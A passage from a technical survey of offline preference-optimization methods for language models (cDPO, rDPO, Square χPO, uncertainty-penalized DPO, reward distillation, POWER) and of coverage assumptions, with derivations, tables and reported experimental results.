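The cDPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two logged responses. In the earlier example, where a beats b and the worst response, c, is never compared, response a is 3.5 billion times as likely as b at the optimum for these settings, but c can have any probability below 100%. Smoothing also doesn't remove the effect that Asadi and colleagues describe, in which both logged responses lose probability, because it changes only how training fits the reward.

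In a network, where responses share parameters, the margin does limit how far training moves. In the one-parameter model from the discussion of the likelihood term, separating a from b also raises c. Unlike DPO, cDPO stops at a finite point there. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of c at that point has risen from 10% in the reference policy to 99.99% if $\varepsilon=0.1$, and to 62% if $\varepsilon=0.4$. Smoothing may therefore reduce the damage, as early stopping or a larger $\beta$ can, but the drift it allows does not depend on the data about c.

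No published theorem appears to give cDPO a single-policy or all-policy coverage guarantee. For general policy classes, a single-policy guarantee like the one that Huang and colleagues prove for χPO is impossible. In the counterexample against DPO+SFT, the two candidate rewards can predict the same gap on every logged pair, so their smoothed losses are equal, and minimizing the loss may return the policy that favours the worthless response. The obstacle to an all-policy guarantee is bias, because even with unlimited clean data covering every response, cDPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$ fits a 90% preference as 82%.

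### The unbiased correction in rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues propose robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the loss on the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}=-\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta.$$

Averaged over random flips at rate $\varepsilon$, this equals the DPO loss on the clean label. To check it, write $L(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, with $\Delta$ now the gap in the direction of the clean label, and leave out the denominator. The recorded label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average is

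$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)-\varepsilon L(-\Delta)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L(-\Delta)-\varepsilon L(\Delta)\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)L(\Delta).$$

For a pair compared many times, rDPO's optimum predicts $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which correctly turns 82% back into 90%.

The linear term has the opposite sign from cDPO's, so rDPO rewards a wide gap. Its gradient weight is $w+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which never falls to zero. A pair has no finite optimum if one response wins a share of $1-\varepsilon$ or more of the comparisons, which is true of every pair that labellers compare only once. On separable data the loss falls without limit, and training keeps widening the gap long after DPO's gradient has faded. The unbiased correction also adds variance. With a random flip, the variance of the loss on one pair is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$,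 which grows with the square of the gap. Correcting for wrong labels can therefore make overoptimization worse.

The table compares the two methods at $\beta=0.1$. A DPO weight is always between 0 and 1. The last column shows how much data rDPO needs as a multiple of what DPO needs with clean labels, according to the bound below.

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO's margin in reward | Odds multiplier at that margin | Lowest weight under rDPO | Data needed by rDPO |
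|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion | 0.125 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1 million | 0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 4,800 | 0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 58 | 2 | 25 times |

Software libraries use the name `label_smoothing` for both corrections. In PyTorch's code for the DPO loss, the setting gives cDPO. In Hugging Face's widely used training library, it gives rDPO when the user selects the "robust" loss. *DPO Trainer*, the library's documentation page, says the setting is off by default and lists 0.1 as a typical value. At 0.1, PyTorch's setting lowers the weight on every pair by 0.1, while Hugging Face's raises it by 0.125.

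The guarantee for rDPO assumes log-linear policies, a known flip rate, and responses drawn from the reference policy. The reference policy's responses must vary in every direction of feature space. With $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs, the shortfall in true reward against the optimum of the KL-regularized problem is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

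Here $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid, and it shrinks exponentially as the range of implicit rewards grows. The factor $\kappa$ compares the spread of features under a policy with their spread under the reference policy and takes the worst case over all policies, so the bound is an all-policy guarantee. The flip rate enters the bound through the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of that factor. If the sampled pairs leave some feature direction untested, the bound has an extra term that shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$. The proof controls the unbounded loss by bounding the size of the parameters. For neural networks, the bound on the parameter error contains a term that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

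### Tests on movie reviews and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the losses on a task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb movie reviews and trained it to continue the first 20 tokens of a review in a positive tone. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives the mean true reward during training.

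| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

cDPO's curve is flatter than DPO's, but it ends lower. DPO with clean labels stays at 0.99 throughout, so the task shows damage from wrong labels and no overoptimization without them. The design also suits rDPO. The clean label always favours the higher-scoring response, so pushing without limit is the right correction for 60% agreement. If cDPO ran with the true rate of 0.4, its optimum would predict a preference of only 52%, a reward gap of 0.08.

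Smoothing did help when the same team trained a separate reward model on the noisy labels and then optimized against it with PPO. Mean reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, whose noise rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates with rDPO, chose 0.1 because it gave the best ranking of held-out pairs, and used the same value for cDPO. They measured how much each method improved on the supervised model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. With GPT-2-large as the policy and Llama-2-13B-chat as the judge, the gains were 22.2% for DPO, 18.3% for cDPO and 24.3% for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, they were 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%.

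cDPO did worse than plain DPO with both models, but its flip rate was not tuned for its own loss. Rafailov and colleagues also found in 2024 that ranking accuracy predicts win rates poorly. The test gives only one final score per method, so it cannot show whether quality rose and then fell.

### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Both losses use one flip rate for the whole dataset, although labellers presumably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Suppose the clean preference is 90% everywhere, but 2% of labels are flipped on easy prompts and 38% on hard ones, an average of 20%. The recorded preferences are then 88% and 60%. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, rDPO has no finite optimum on the easy prompts and predicts only 66% on the hard ones. Using each pair's own flip rate in the rDPO loss would make it unbiased again, but that rate cannot be estimated from the labels alone, because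 a recorded preference of 60% could be a true 60% with no flips or a true 90% with 37.5% of labels flipped. Estimating it requires more information, such as who labelled the pair.

Huang, Sharma and Mao estimate the rate $\varepsilon$ from the model's own predictions. Their method, confidence-aware label smoothing, groups pairs by how confidently the model predicts the label, then sets $\varepsilon$ for each group to the share of recorded labels that disagree with the prediction. At the optimum, a recorded preference of 90% becomes a prediction of 82%, but a unanimous preference stays at 100%, so there is no finite margin where the labels agree. A network that memorizes its training pairs stops disagreeing with them, so the estimated rate should fall and the margin widen as training goes on. The method slows this down by using a starting value and a running average over all past batches.

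Huang, Sharma and Mao tested the method on Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B with preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. GPT-4 and a reward model each rated its responses above the DPO baseline's more often than below. On Zephyr-7B, it won against all three smoothing settings they tried for the baseline. They trained the smaller model for one pass through the data and the larger for two. They list sparse or poor data as a weakness because it makes the confidence estimates unreliable.

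*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that report label noise of 20% to 40% from both human and language-model labellers, and one that found 10% more noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. To address this, it gives uncertain pairs a smaller gradient weight.

*DPO-PRO* instead optimizes against the worst label distribution near the recorded one. If the true probability that the chosen response wins may be up to $\delta$ lower than recorded, the worst case adds $\delta\Delta$ to the loss when the gap $\Delta$ is positive. This is cDPO's label-smoothing penalty with $\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. *DPO-PRO* penalizes overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and the paper reports better robustness to noisy preferences on standard benchmarks and a public health task.

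The 2026 method *RE-PO* also does not assume that all labels are equally reliable. It attributes unreliable labels to differences in expertise, inconsistent instructions, and careless or hostile labellers. Weighting the logged pairs better would still not determine the probability the model gives to a response that no labeller has seen.

### Wrong labels and poor coverage together

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, treat both problems in one objective. They keep the part of χPO that makes it pessimistic, which is the density ratio itself added to its logarithm:

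$$h=\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)-\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}\right),\qquad \phi(u)=u+\log u.$$

They then replace the logistic loss with a squared error. Let $\bar z$ be $+1$ if the label favours $y_1$ and $-1$ if it favours $y_0$, and let $m=2\sigma(\beta h)-1$ be the model's prediction on the same scale, with $\beta h$ clipped to twice the reward range. The loss on a pair is

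$$\big(m-c\,\bar z\big)^2,\qquad c=\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The factor $c$ corrects for random label flips, as in rDPO. Flips multiply the average label by $1-2\varepsilon$, and $c$ restores it to the clean average $m^\star$. Since $\bar z^2=1$, the expected loss is $(m-m^\star)^2$ plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, so flips do not change the optimum.

In Zhou and colleagues' setting, the flips are deliberate and protect labellers' privacy. A mechanism called randomized response flips each label with probability $1/(1+e^{s})$, where a smaller $s$ gives stronger privacy. At $s=1$ it flips 27% of labels, so $c=2.2$ and the learner needs very roughly five times as many pairs.

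The squared error also limits the influence of a wrong label. Under the logistic loss, a mislabelled pair that the model confidently ranks against its label can have an arbitrarily large loss, whereas the squared error on a probability, without the factor $c$, never exceeds 1. This bound matters under Huber corruption, a harsher noise model in which each label has probability $\alpha$ of coming from an arbitrary distribution that may differ from pair to pair. Flip rates that depend on the example are a special case, as long as none exceeds $\alpha$.

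For random flips, Zhou and colleagues claim a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ under single-policy concentrability, for general policy classes. They criticize rDPO's guarantee because its rate is suboptimal in the linear case and its error does not vanish in the general case. As in χPO, both responses in each pair must come from the reference policy. Under Huber corruption, where no method can remove all of the error, they claim the first meaningful guarantee for any alignment method. If a response truly wins 60% of the time but a fifth of the labels always go against it, it wins only 48% of the recorded comparisons, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not correct the order.

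Corruption is also worse after the privacy step than before it, because the factor $c$ multiplies any change made to the labels after the deliberate flips. At $s=1$, with evenly matched responses and 5% of labels corrupted in one direction, the estimated average label moves by 0.05 if the corruption comes before the flips and by 0.11 if it comes after.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the squared error may also be of interest with DPO's plain log-ratio. That version would correct for flipped labels in the same way but would lack the density-ratio term on which the single-policy guarantee depends. They present their work as a theoretical study, and none of the five contributions they list is an experiment.

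## What do objectives with an explicit estimate of reward uncertainty add?

The chi-squared penalty, the likelihood term and label smoothing all constrain a policy without measuring how uncertain any particular reward is. Several groups have instead tried to subtract an explicit margin from each estimated reward, as in the earlier two-option example, which requires estimating the uncertainty first.

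### Lowering each reward by a radius

The simplest version comes from Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*. Each response has an estimated reward $\hat r$ and an uncertainty radius $\kappa$, and its true reward may lie anywhere within $\kappa$ of the estimate. Whatever the policy, the worst case puts every reward at the bottom of its interval, $\hat r-\kappa$. The usual KL formula then gives

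$$\pi_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y))/\beta}}{Z'(x)},\qquad \frac{\pi_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\hat r}(y\mid x)}=\frac{Z(x)}{Z'(x)}\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the normalizing constants of the policies without and with the radii. The radius multiplies a response's optimal probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$, up to a factor shared by all responses to the prompt. At $\beta=0.1$, a radius of 0.5 lowers a response's probability about 150-fold relative to that of a response with no uncertainty.

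Two responses from the discussion of the KL penalty show what a good radius can achieve. B has a reference probability of one in a million, and its reward estimate is too high by 2. G has a reference probability of 1 in 100, and its true reward is 0.5 higher than that of the alternatives. Suppose B appears in one comparison and G in 2,000, each response's radius is $c$ divided by the square root of the number of comparisons containing it, and the alternatives have no radius.

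| c | Radius of B | Radius of G | Probability of B | Probability of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 77% | 57% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 55% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.0001% | 49% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.45 | nearly 0 | 1.7% |

A larger $\beta$ would limit the probability gains of both responses, but an explicit radius can treat them differently because it depends on the evidence for each one. The radius gives little protection if $c$ is too small, while too large a $c$ leaves G with hardly more probability than it had under the reference policy.

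This method considers the worst case for the policy's own reward rather than for its improvement over the reference policy. Suppose two responses have equal estimated rewards and equal reference probabilities, with uncertainty radii of 0.1 and 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the robust policy favours the first by 55 to 1, although nothing suggests that it is better. If the objective used the worst-case improvement instead, any change from the reference policy could reduce the reward, so the policy would stay at the reference.

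### Setting the radius from comparison counts

Ahmed and colleagues treat the responses to a prompt as points in a graph and the comparisons between them as links. The matrix $L$ has each response's total number of comparisons on its diagonal and minus the number of comparisons between two responses elsewhere. With $L^\dagger$ as its pseudo-inverse, the radius of response $a$ is

$$\kappa(a)=\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{(L^\dagger)_{aa}},\qquad \rho=\frac{C}{s^2}\Big(A+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

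where $A$ is the number of responses, $s$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps, and $C$ is a constant without a stated value. Ahmed and colleagues prove that for a given prompt, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every true reward lies within its radius of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The rewards must be bounded and the graph connected, so that a chain of comparisons links any two responses.

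Combined with the earlier argument about lower bounds, this means that the policy falls short of any comparator on the KL-regularized objective by at most twice the average radius over the comparator's responses. This single-policy protection does not require a convex class of rewards, but the responses must form a small, well-connected set.

The formula gives odd results on ordinary preference data. If a prompt has only two responses, which labellers compared $N$ times, both have $(L^\dagger)_{aa}=1/(4N)$. The radii are equal and cancel in the normalization, so the robust policy is the same as the one without radii for any $N$. A response that appears in no comparison has only zeros in its row of $L$, so the formula gives it a radius of zero, which should mean certainty. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a connected graph, but nearly every response a language model could give appears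 in no comparison.

The experiments avoid the problem in two ways. In one, Ahmed and colleagues use a gridworld, a small simulated task with risky and safe actions, and spread the comparisons very unevenly over the actions. With twice the randomness in the environment, robust DPO earned an average return of 0.609, against 0.570 for DPO, and violated the task's constraints 73% less.

The other experiment uses the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaces the radius with an ambiguity score based on the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. Reweighting a trained DPO model by this score left its accuracy at ranking pairs at 58%, with a confidence interval of 48% to 67%, which corresponds to about 100 test pairs. The log-probability gap grew from 21.97 to 23.05. Neither accuracy nor the gap measures the quality of the responses the model writes, and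 a wider gap doesn't show more caution, because overoptimized models also have wide gaps.

### Uncertainty inside the DPO loss

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, take the uncertainty $u(x,y)$ from an outside source, such as an ensemble of reward models. They start from the same subtraction, $r-u$, and follow the derivation of DPO. With $\Delta$ as the gap in implicit reward, as before, the loss on a pair becomes

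$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)\big).$$

An uncertain chosen response now needs a smaller gap to reach the same loss, so the gradient pushes it up less, and an uncertain rejected response is pushed down more. Equal uncertainties cancel, as they do with the graph-based radii. To prevent this, Houliston and colleagues prefer to multiply the reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their loss is then

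$$-\log\sigma\big(e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}\,\hat r(x,y_w)-e^{u(x,y_l)/\tau}\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If both responses have the same uncertainty $u$, this is the DPO loss with $\beta$ multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. The method therefore gives uncertain pairs a larger $\beta$. At the setting that worked best, a pair of average uncertainty has a $\beta$ of 0.78 instead of 0.6.

The multiplication isn't always pessimistic, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises it, which would make an uncertain bad response look better. The Bradley-Terry model determines only reward differences, so whether a reward is negative depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. For the same reason, $\log Z(x)$ does not cancel when the two responses' uncertainties differ. Houliston and colleagues drop it by assuming that $Z(x)$ is close to 1.

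Both losses still go to zero as the gap grows, so neither has a finite stopping point for a pair that labellers compared once. They also evaluate uncertainty only on logged responses, so in the example with three responses and one comparison, the probability of the worst response, c, is as unconstrained as under plain DPO. Houliston and colleagues support their argument with the gradient and experiments but give no bound on performance.

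The experiments tested the losses on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The uncertainty estimates came from five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a random 90% of the data, with an average accuracy of 67% on test pairs. For each penalty, the table uses the setting that did best on all prompts. It gives the mean reward of the models' responses to 500 test prompts and to the 50 prompts whose logged responses had the most uncertain rewards.

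| Model | All 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Subtraction, 30% strength | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplication, 30% strength | 0.099 | −0.083 |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 0.306 | −0.350 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the gain from multiplication is probably not noise. However, the scores appear to come from the same reward ensemble that supplied the uncertainties, so an error shared by its members would affect both training and evaluation. DPO itself barely improved on the supervised model, so this is a weak test of whether the penalty prevents a later decline.

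### Distilling a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, separate the estimation of rewards from the training of the policy but keep DPO's offline procedure. They train a reward model $r$ on the preference data, use it once to score pairs of responses, and then fit the policy's implicit reward to those scores:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)=\mathbb E_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\hat r(x,y_1)+\hat r(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

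The target is the finite gap that the reward model assigns, so a pair compared only once no longer has an infinite target. IPO is the special case in which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is the same for every pair. The pairs need no labels, so a developer can add as many as the budget allows. The reward model can also be larger than the policy.

Theorem 1 in their paper states that the policy with the lowest distillation loss also maximizes the KL-regularized RLHF objective for $r$, provided the pairs cover every possible response. If the pairs contain only responses a and b, the loss does not determine the probability of a third response c. Adding pairs that contain c does determine it, but the result depends on the reward model's estimate for a response that no labeller has compared. Distillation alone therefore has the same optimum as RLHF and the same exposure to reward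 errors.

### The worst case over a family of reward models

To add pessimism, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a family $\mathcal S$ of plausible ones and maximize the policy's smallest improvement over the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They then swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the value of the optimal policy $\pi_r$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, the same quantity that VPO penalizes when it calibrates on the reference policy. The problem becomes a search through the family for the reward model whose optimal policy minimizes this KL divergence, which is also the model under which optimization gains the least.

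The exchange requires a convex family, and a list of five reward models is not convex. Suppose a prompt has two responses with equal reference probability, and the family contains the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). The worst-case optimum is the reference policy, because moving towards either response lowers the expected reward under one of the two rewards. The equivalent form instead returns the optimal policy for one of the rewards, which at $\beta=0.1$ puts 99.995% of the probability on a single response. If the other reward is the true one, this policy's expected reward is about 0.5 lower than the reference policy's. Adding the average of the two rewards to the family fixes this, as it did in the counterexample to DPO+SFT.

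For training, Fisch and colleagues relax the search into a loss with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal S}\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(r,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

In this loss, the minimum over the family selects the reward model that the policy already matches best, and the pessimism comes from the KL term. With a single reward model, the KL term can still be interpreted as pessimism over all rewards whose gaps lie within some average distance of that model's. Adding the same term to plain DPO gives a method called pessimistic DPO, which has the same loss as VPO with reference samples.

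### Tests on biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues tested these losses on Reddit summarization, using training data deliberately biased towards short or long summaries. They trained an oracle reward model on human preferences, relabelled all pairs with it, and used its score as the true reward. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. At 20%, the shorter summary usually won in the training data, although the oracle tended to prefer longer ones overall.

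One method trained five reward models on subsets of each training set in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. The policies, built on Google's PaLM 2-XS, trained for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about five passes through the data. Fisch and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of seven values of $\beta$ for each method.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods scored significantly higher than DPO and IPO ($p<0.01$), and the ensemble of five was generally the best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single model did best. Pessimistic DPO showed no advantage over the distillation methods, so most of the gain apparently came from the explicit reward model, not the KL term.

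The ensemble worked because its designers knew which bias to vary. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on subsets that favoured long ones. When the designers instead built an ensemble from checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain.

Without a deliberate bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble method beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble method won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

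### POWER: an adversary without a reference policy

An adversary can stand in for the uncertainty estimate, as in the problem that Liu and colleagues solve. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, keep that adversary but remove the KL penalty. Their reason is that the penalty holds the policy near the reference policy even where the data support a large change. They replace it with a weighted entropy, $-\sum_y w(y)\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which favours spreading probability over many responses. With weights $w(y)=1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response, their method POWER minimizes

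$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}.$$

POWER's objective is close to SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token in place of the density ratio. POWER adds a likelihood term on the chosen response and derives its margin from the theory, whereas SimPO uses a fixed margin that users have to tune.

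POWER's guarantee has the same form as Liu and colleagues' single-policy bound, but it replaces the comparator's KL divergence from the reference policy, which can be infinite, with the logarithm of the product of the maximum length and the vocabulary size. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 19. The theorem covers the adversarial problem, and going from that problem to the loss above again requires regularity conditions on the class of rewards.

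Rashidinejad and Tian also construct a problem with three options in which the data cover the best option well but contain a poor option only once. With at least 10% probability, the poor option wins its comparison, and DPO, IPO and SimPO then fall short by more than 0.15, however large the dataset. χPO with $\beta\le 1/3$ also falls short by more than 0.15, which doesn't contradict its guarantee because the data here don't come from the reference policy. POWER finds the best policy in the class when $\eta$ exceeds roughly $4.7/n$.

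In the opposite case, a good initial model favours an option that appears rarely in the data and loses by chance. POWER then falls short by more than 0.2 for any choice of parameters. Its guarantee is relative to policies that the data cover, which do not include the initial model.

### Labels that move towards the model

Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training to protect a good initial model. Each label moves at a rate $\nu$ towards the value that would make the pair's gradient zero. If labellers rarely compared a pair, its label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps its initial preference.

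Their equations for this process have a simple resting point. Let $d$ be the gap between the model's scores for two responses, $d_0$ its initial value, $p$ the recorded preference, $q$ the pair's share of all comparisons and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Training stops at

$$d-d_0=\frac{\alpha q}{\nu}\,\big(p-\sigma(d)\big),$$

which is also the optimum of a preference loss with a quadratic penalty on moving away from $d_0$. For a recorded preference of 90% and a model that starts at 50%, the final preference is 50.1% if $\alpha q/\nu$ is 0.01, 58% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 100. The strength of the pull depends on the pair's share of the comparisons and not on their number, so 1,000 comparisons out of 100,000 count no more than one out of 100. In a dataset with one comparison per pair, every pair has the same share, and the rule pulls them all back equally.

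Rashidinejad and Tian trained Llama-3-8B models on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In half of the tests, the datasets supplied the responses, and in the other half the initial model wrote them and a reward model ranked them. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | HelpSteer2, dataset's responses | HelpSteer2, model's own | UltraFeedback, dataset's responses | UltraFeedback, model's own |
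|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 2.4 | 23.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 |
| DPO | 10.0 | 29.6 | 13.3 | 38.4 |
| DPO+SFT | 7.9 | 27.0 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| χPO | 5.1 | 35.8 | 8.9 | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 13.7 | 32.6 | 16.4 | 26.8 |
| POWER | 19.0 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 38.0 |
| POWER with moving labels | 21.5 | 34.8 | 17.3 | 41.5 |

POWER's lead over DPO is largest where the datasets supplied the responses, which is where the theory predicts that rare responses do the most harm. But SimPO, which has no pessimism, also beats DPO in both of those columns, so dividing by length may explain part of the lead. These end-of-training scores don't show whether quality had peaked earlier. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, POWER with moving labels kept or improved the initial model's accuracy, while DPO and SimPO sometimes lowered it substantially.

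### Cost and shared errors

POWER takes no more compute than DPO and doesn't need the reference model during training. An ensemble takes more compute. Fisch and colleagues report about 0.1 training steps per second for both policies and reward models, using 32 chips for a policy and 16 for a reward model. At that speed, training five reward models for 3,000 steps each would take about 670 chip-hours, compared with 890 for one policy run. A developer who tries seven values of $\beta$ can reuse the same reward models for all of them. Graph-based radii need almost no computation, but they need many comparisons among the same few responses, which are expensive to collect.

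An ensemble measures how much its members disagree, but members trained on the same data can agree on a mistake. Suppose a type of response is worth 0, and five reward models score it between 0.9 and 1.1 because they all learned the same bias. Subtracting their standard deviation still leaves an estimate far above 0. Houliston and colleagues train each reward model on a random 90% of one dataset, so any two of them share about nine tenths of their data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in 2023 that reward ensembles reduce reward hacking in RLHF but do not eliminate it.

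A wider family of reward models is more likely to contain a reward close to the true one, but it also makes the policy more cautious. Fisch and colleagues warn that if the family is too rich, some member will penalize almost any change from the reference policy, and the trained model will be nearly identical to it.

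## Are the coverage assumptions realistic for language models?

Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained model performs nearly as well as any comparator policy that the data cover. The guarantee is of little use if the data cover only near copies of the reference policy. How much a covered policy can improve on the reference depends on the kind of change it makes.

### Which policies have a small coefficient

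Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose no two responses tie, and let $u$ be the share of reference responses that score below a given response. Under the reference policy, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the density ratio between best-of-$n$ and the reference policy. Averaging the squared ratio over the reference policy gives

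$$C=\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ for the chi-squared divergence, defined without the factor of one half. This equals this coefficient minus one. Ties can only lower the coefficient, because tied responses share the average of their ratios.

The formula does not include response length. In the table, the score is the true reward, and the last column assumes that rewards for a prompt are normally distributed under the reference policy.

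| n | Coverage coefficient | Gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 32 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 128 | 2.8 |

Best-of-16 is a much better policy than the reference, and a dataset of ordinary size covers it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can beat the reference by more than $\sqrt{C-1}$ standard deviations of reward, so a coverage coefficient $C$ near 1 allows only a small improvement.

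Tasks with many correct answers work similarly. Suppose the reference policy solves a mathematics problem in one attempt out of five. A policy that samples from it until a solution is correct gives every correct solution five times its reference probability, so its coefficient is 5 even if each correct solution has a probability of one in a trillion. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the expected number of attempts before the model produces an optimal response, averaged over prompts. Hard prompts dominate that average. If the model succeeds half the time on 90% of prompts and once in a thousand attempts on the rest, the average is 102.

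A policy that always gives one fixed response has a coverage coefficient equal to the inverse of that response's reference probability. For a 200-token response, the coefficient is about 7.5 if the geometric mean probability per token is 0.99, and about 1.4 billion if it is 0.9. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses this measure for a model's single most likely response, and also gives a looser version that counts responses nearly as likely. It suggests that the value may be small on standard tasks, citing evidence that models often produce good responses when sampled repeatedly. This is more plausible for short answers than for essays.

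Small changes at every token compound quickly. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two words with equal probability at each step, and the new policy chooses one of them 61% of the time. The coefficient is about 1.05 for one token, about 17,000 ($1.05^{200}$) for 200 independent tokens, and more than $10^{21}$ for 1,000. Best-of-16 on a 200-token response has a factor of only 1.011 per token, because it selects among whole responses and leaves most word choices unchanged. A new tone or favourite phrasing throughout a long answer can therefore be covered less well than a large gain in correctness.

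### Estimating coverage from samples

A developer who can compute both probabilities can estimate the KL divergence by sampling from the trained policy and averaging the log-ratio. Since the KL divergence is at most $\log C$, a KL divergence of 10 nats means that $C$ is at least 22,000. Estimating $C$ itself by sampling is much harder. In the 200-token example, the KL divergence is about 5 nats and a typical response has a density ratio of about 150, but the average ratio is 17,000. Half of that average comes from roughly one response in 600, with ratios around a million. A few hundred samples would usually miss those responses and give an estimate that is far too low.

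Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average with a tail probability. Their coverage profile, applied to a comparator $\pi$ and a reference policy, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

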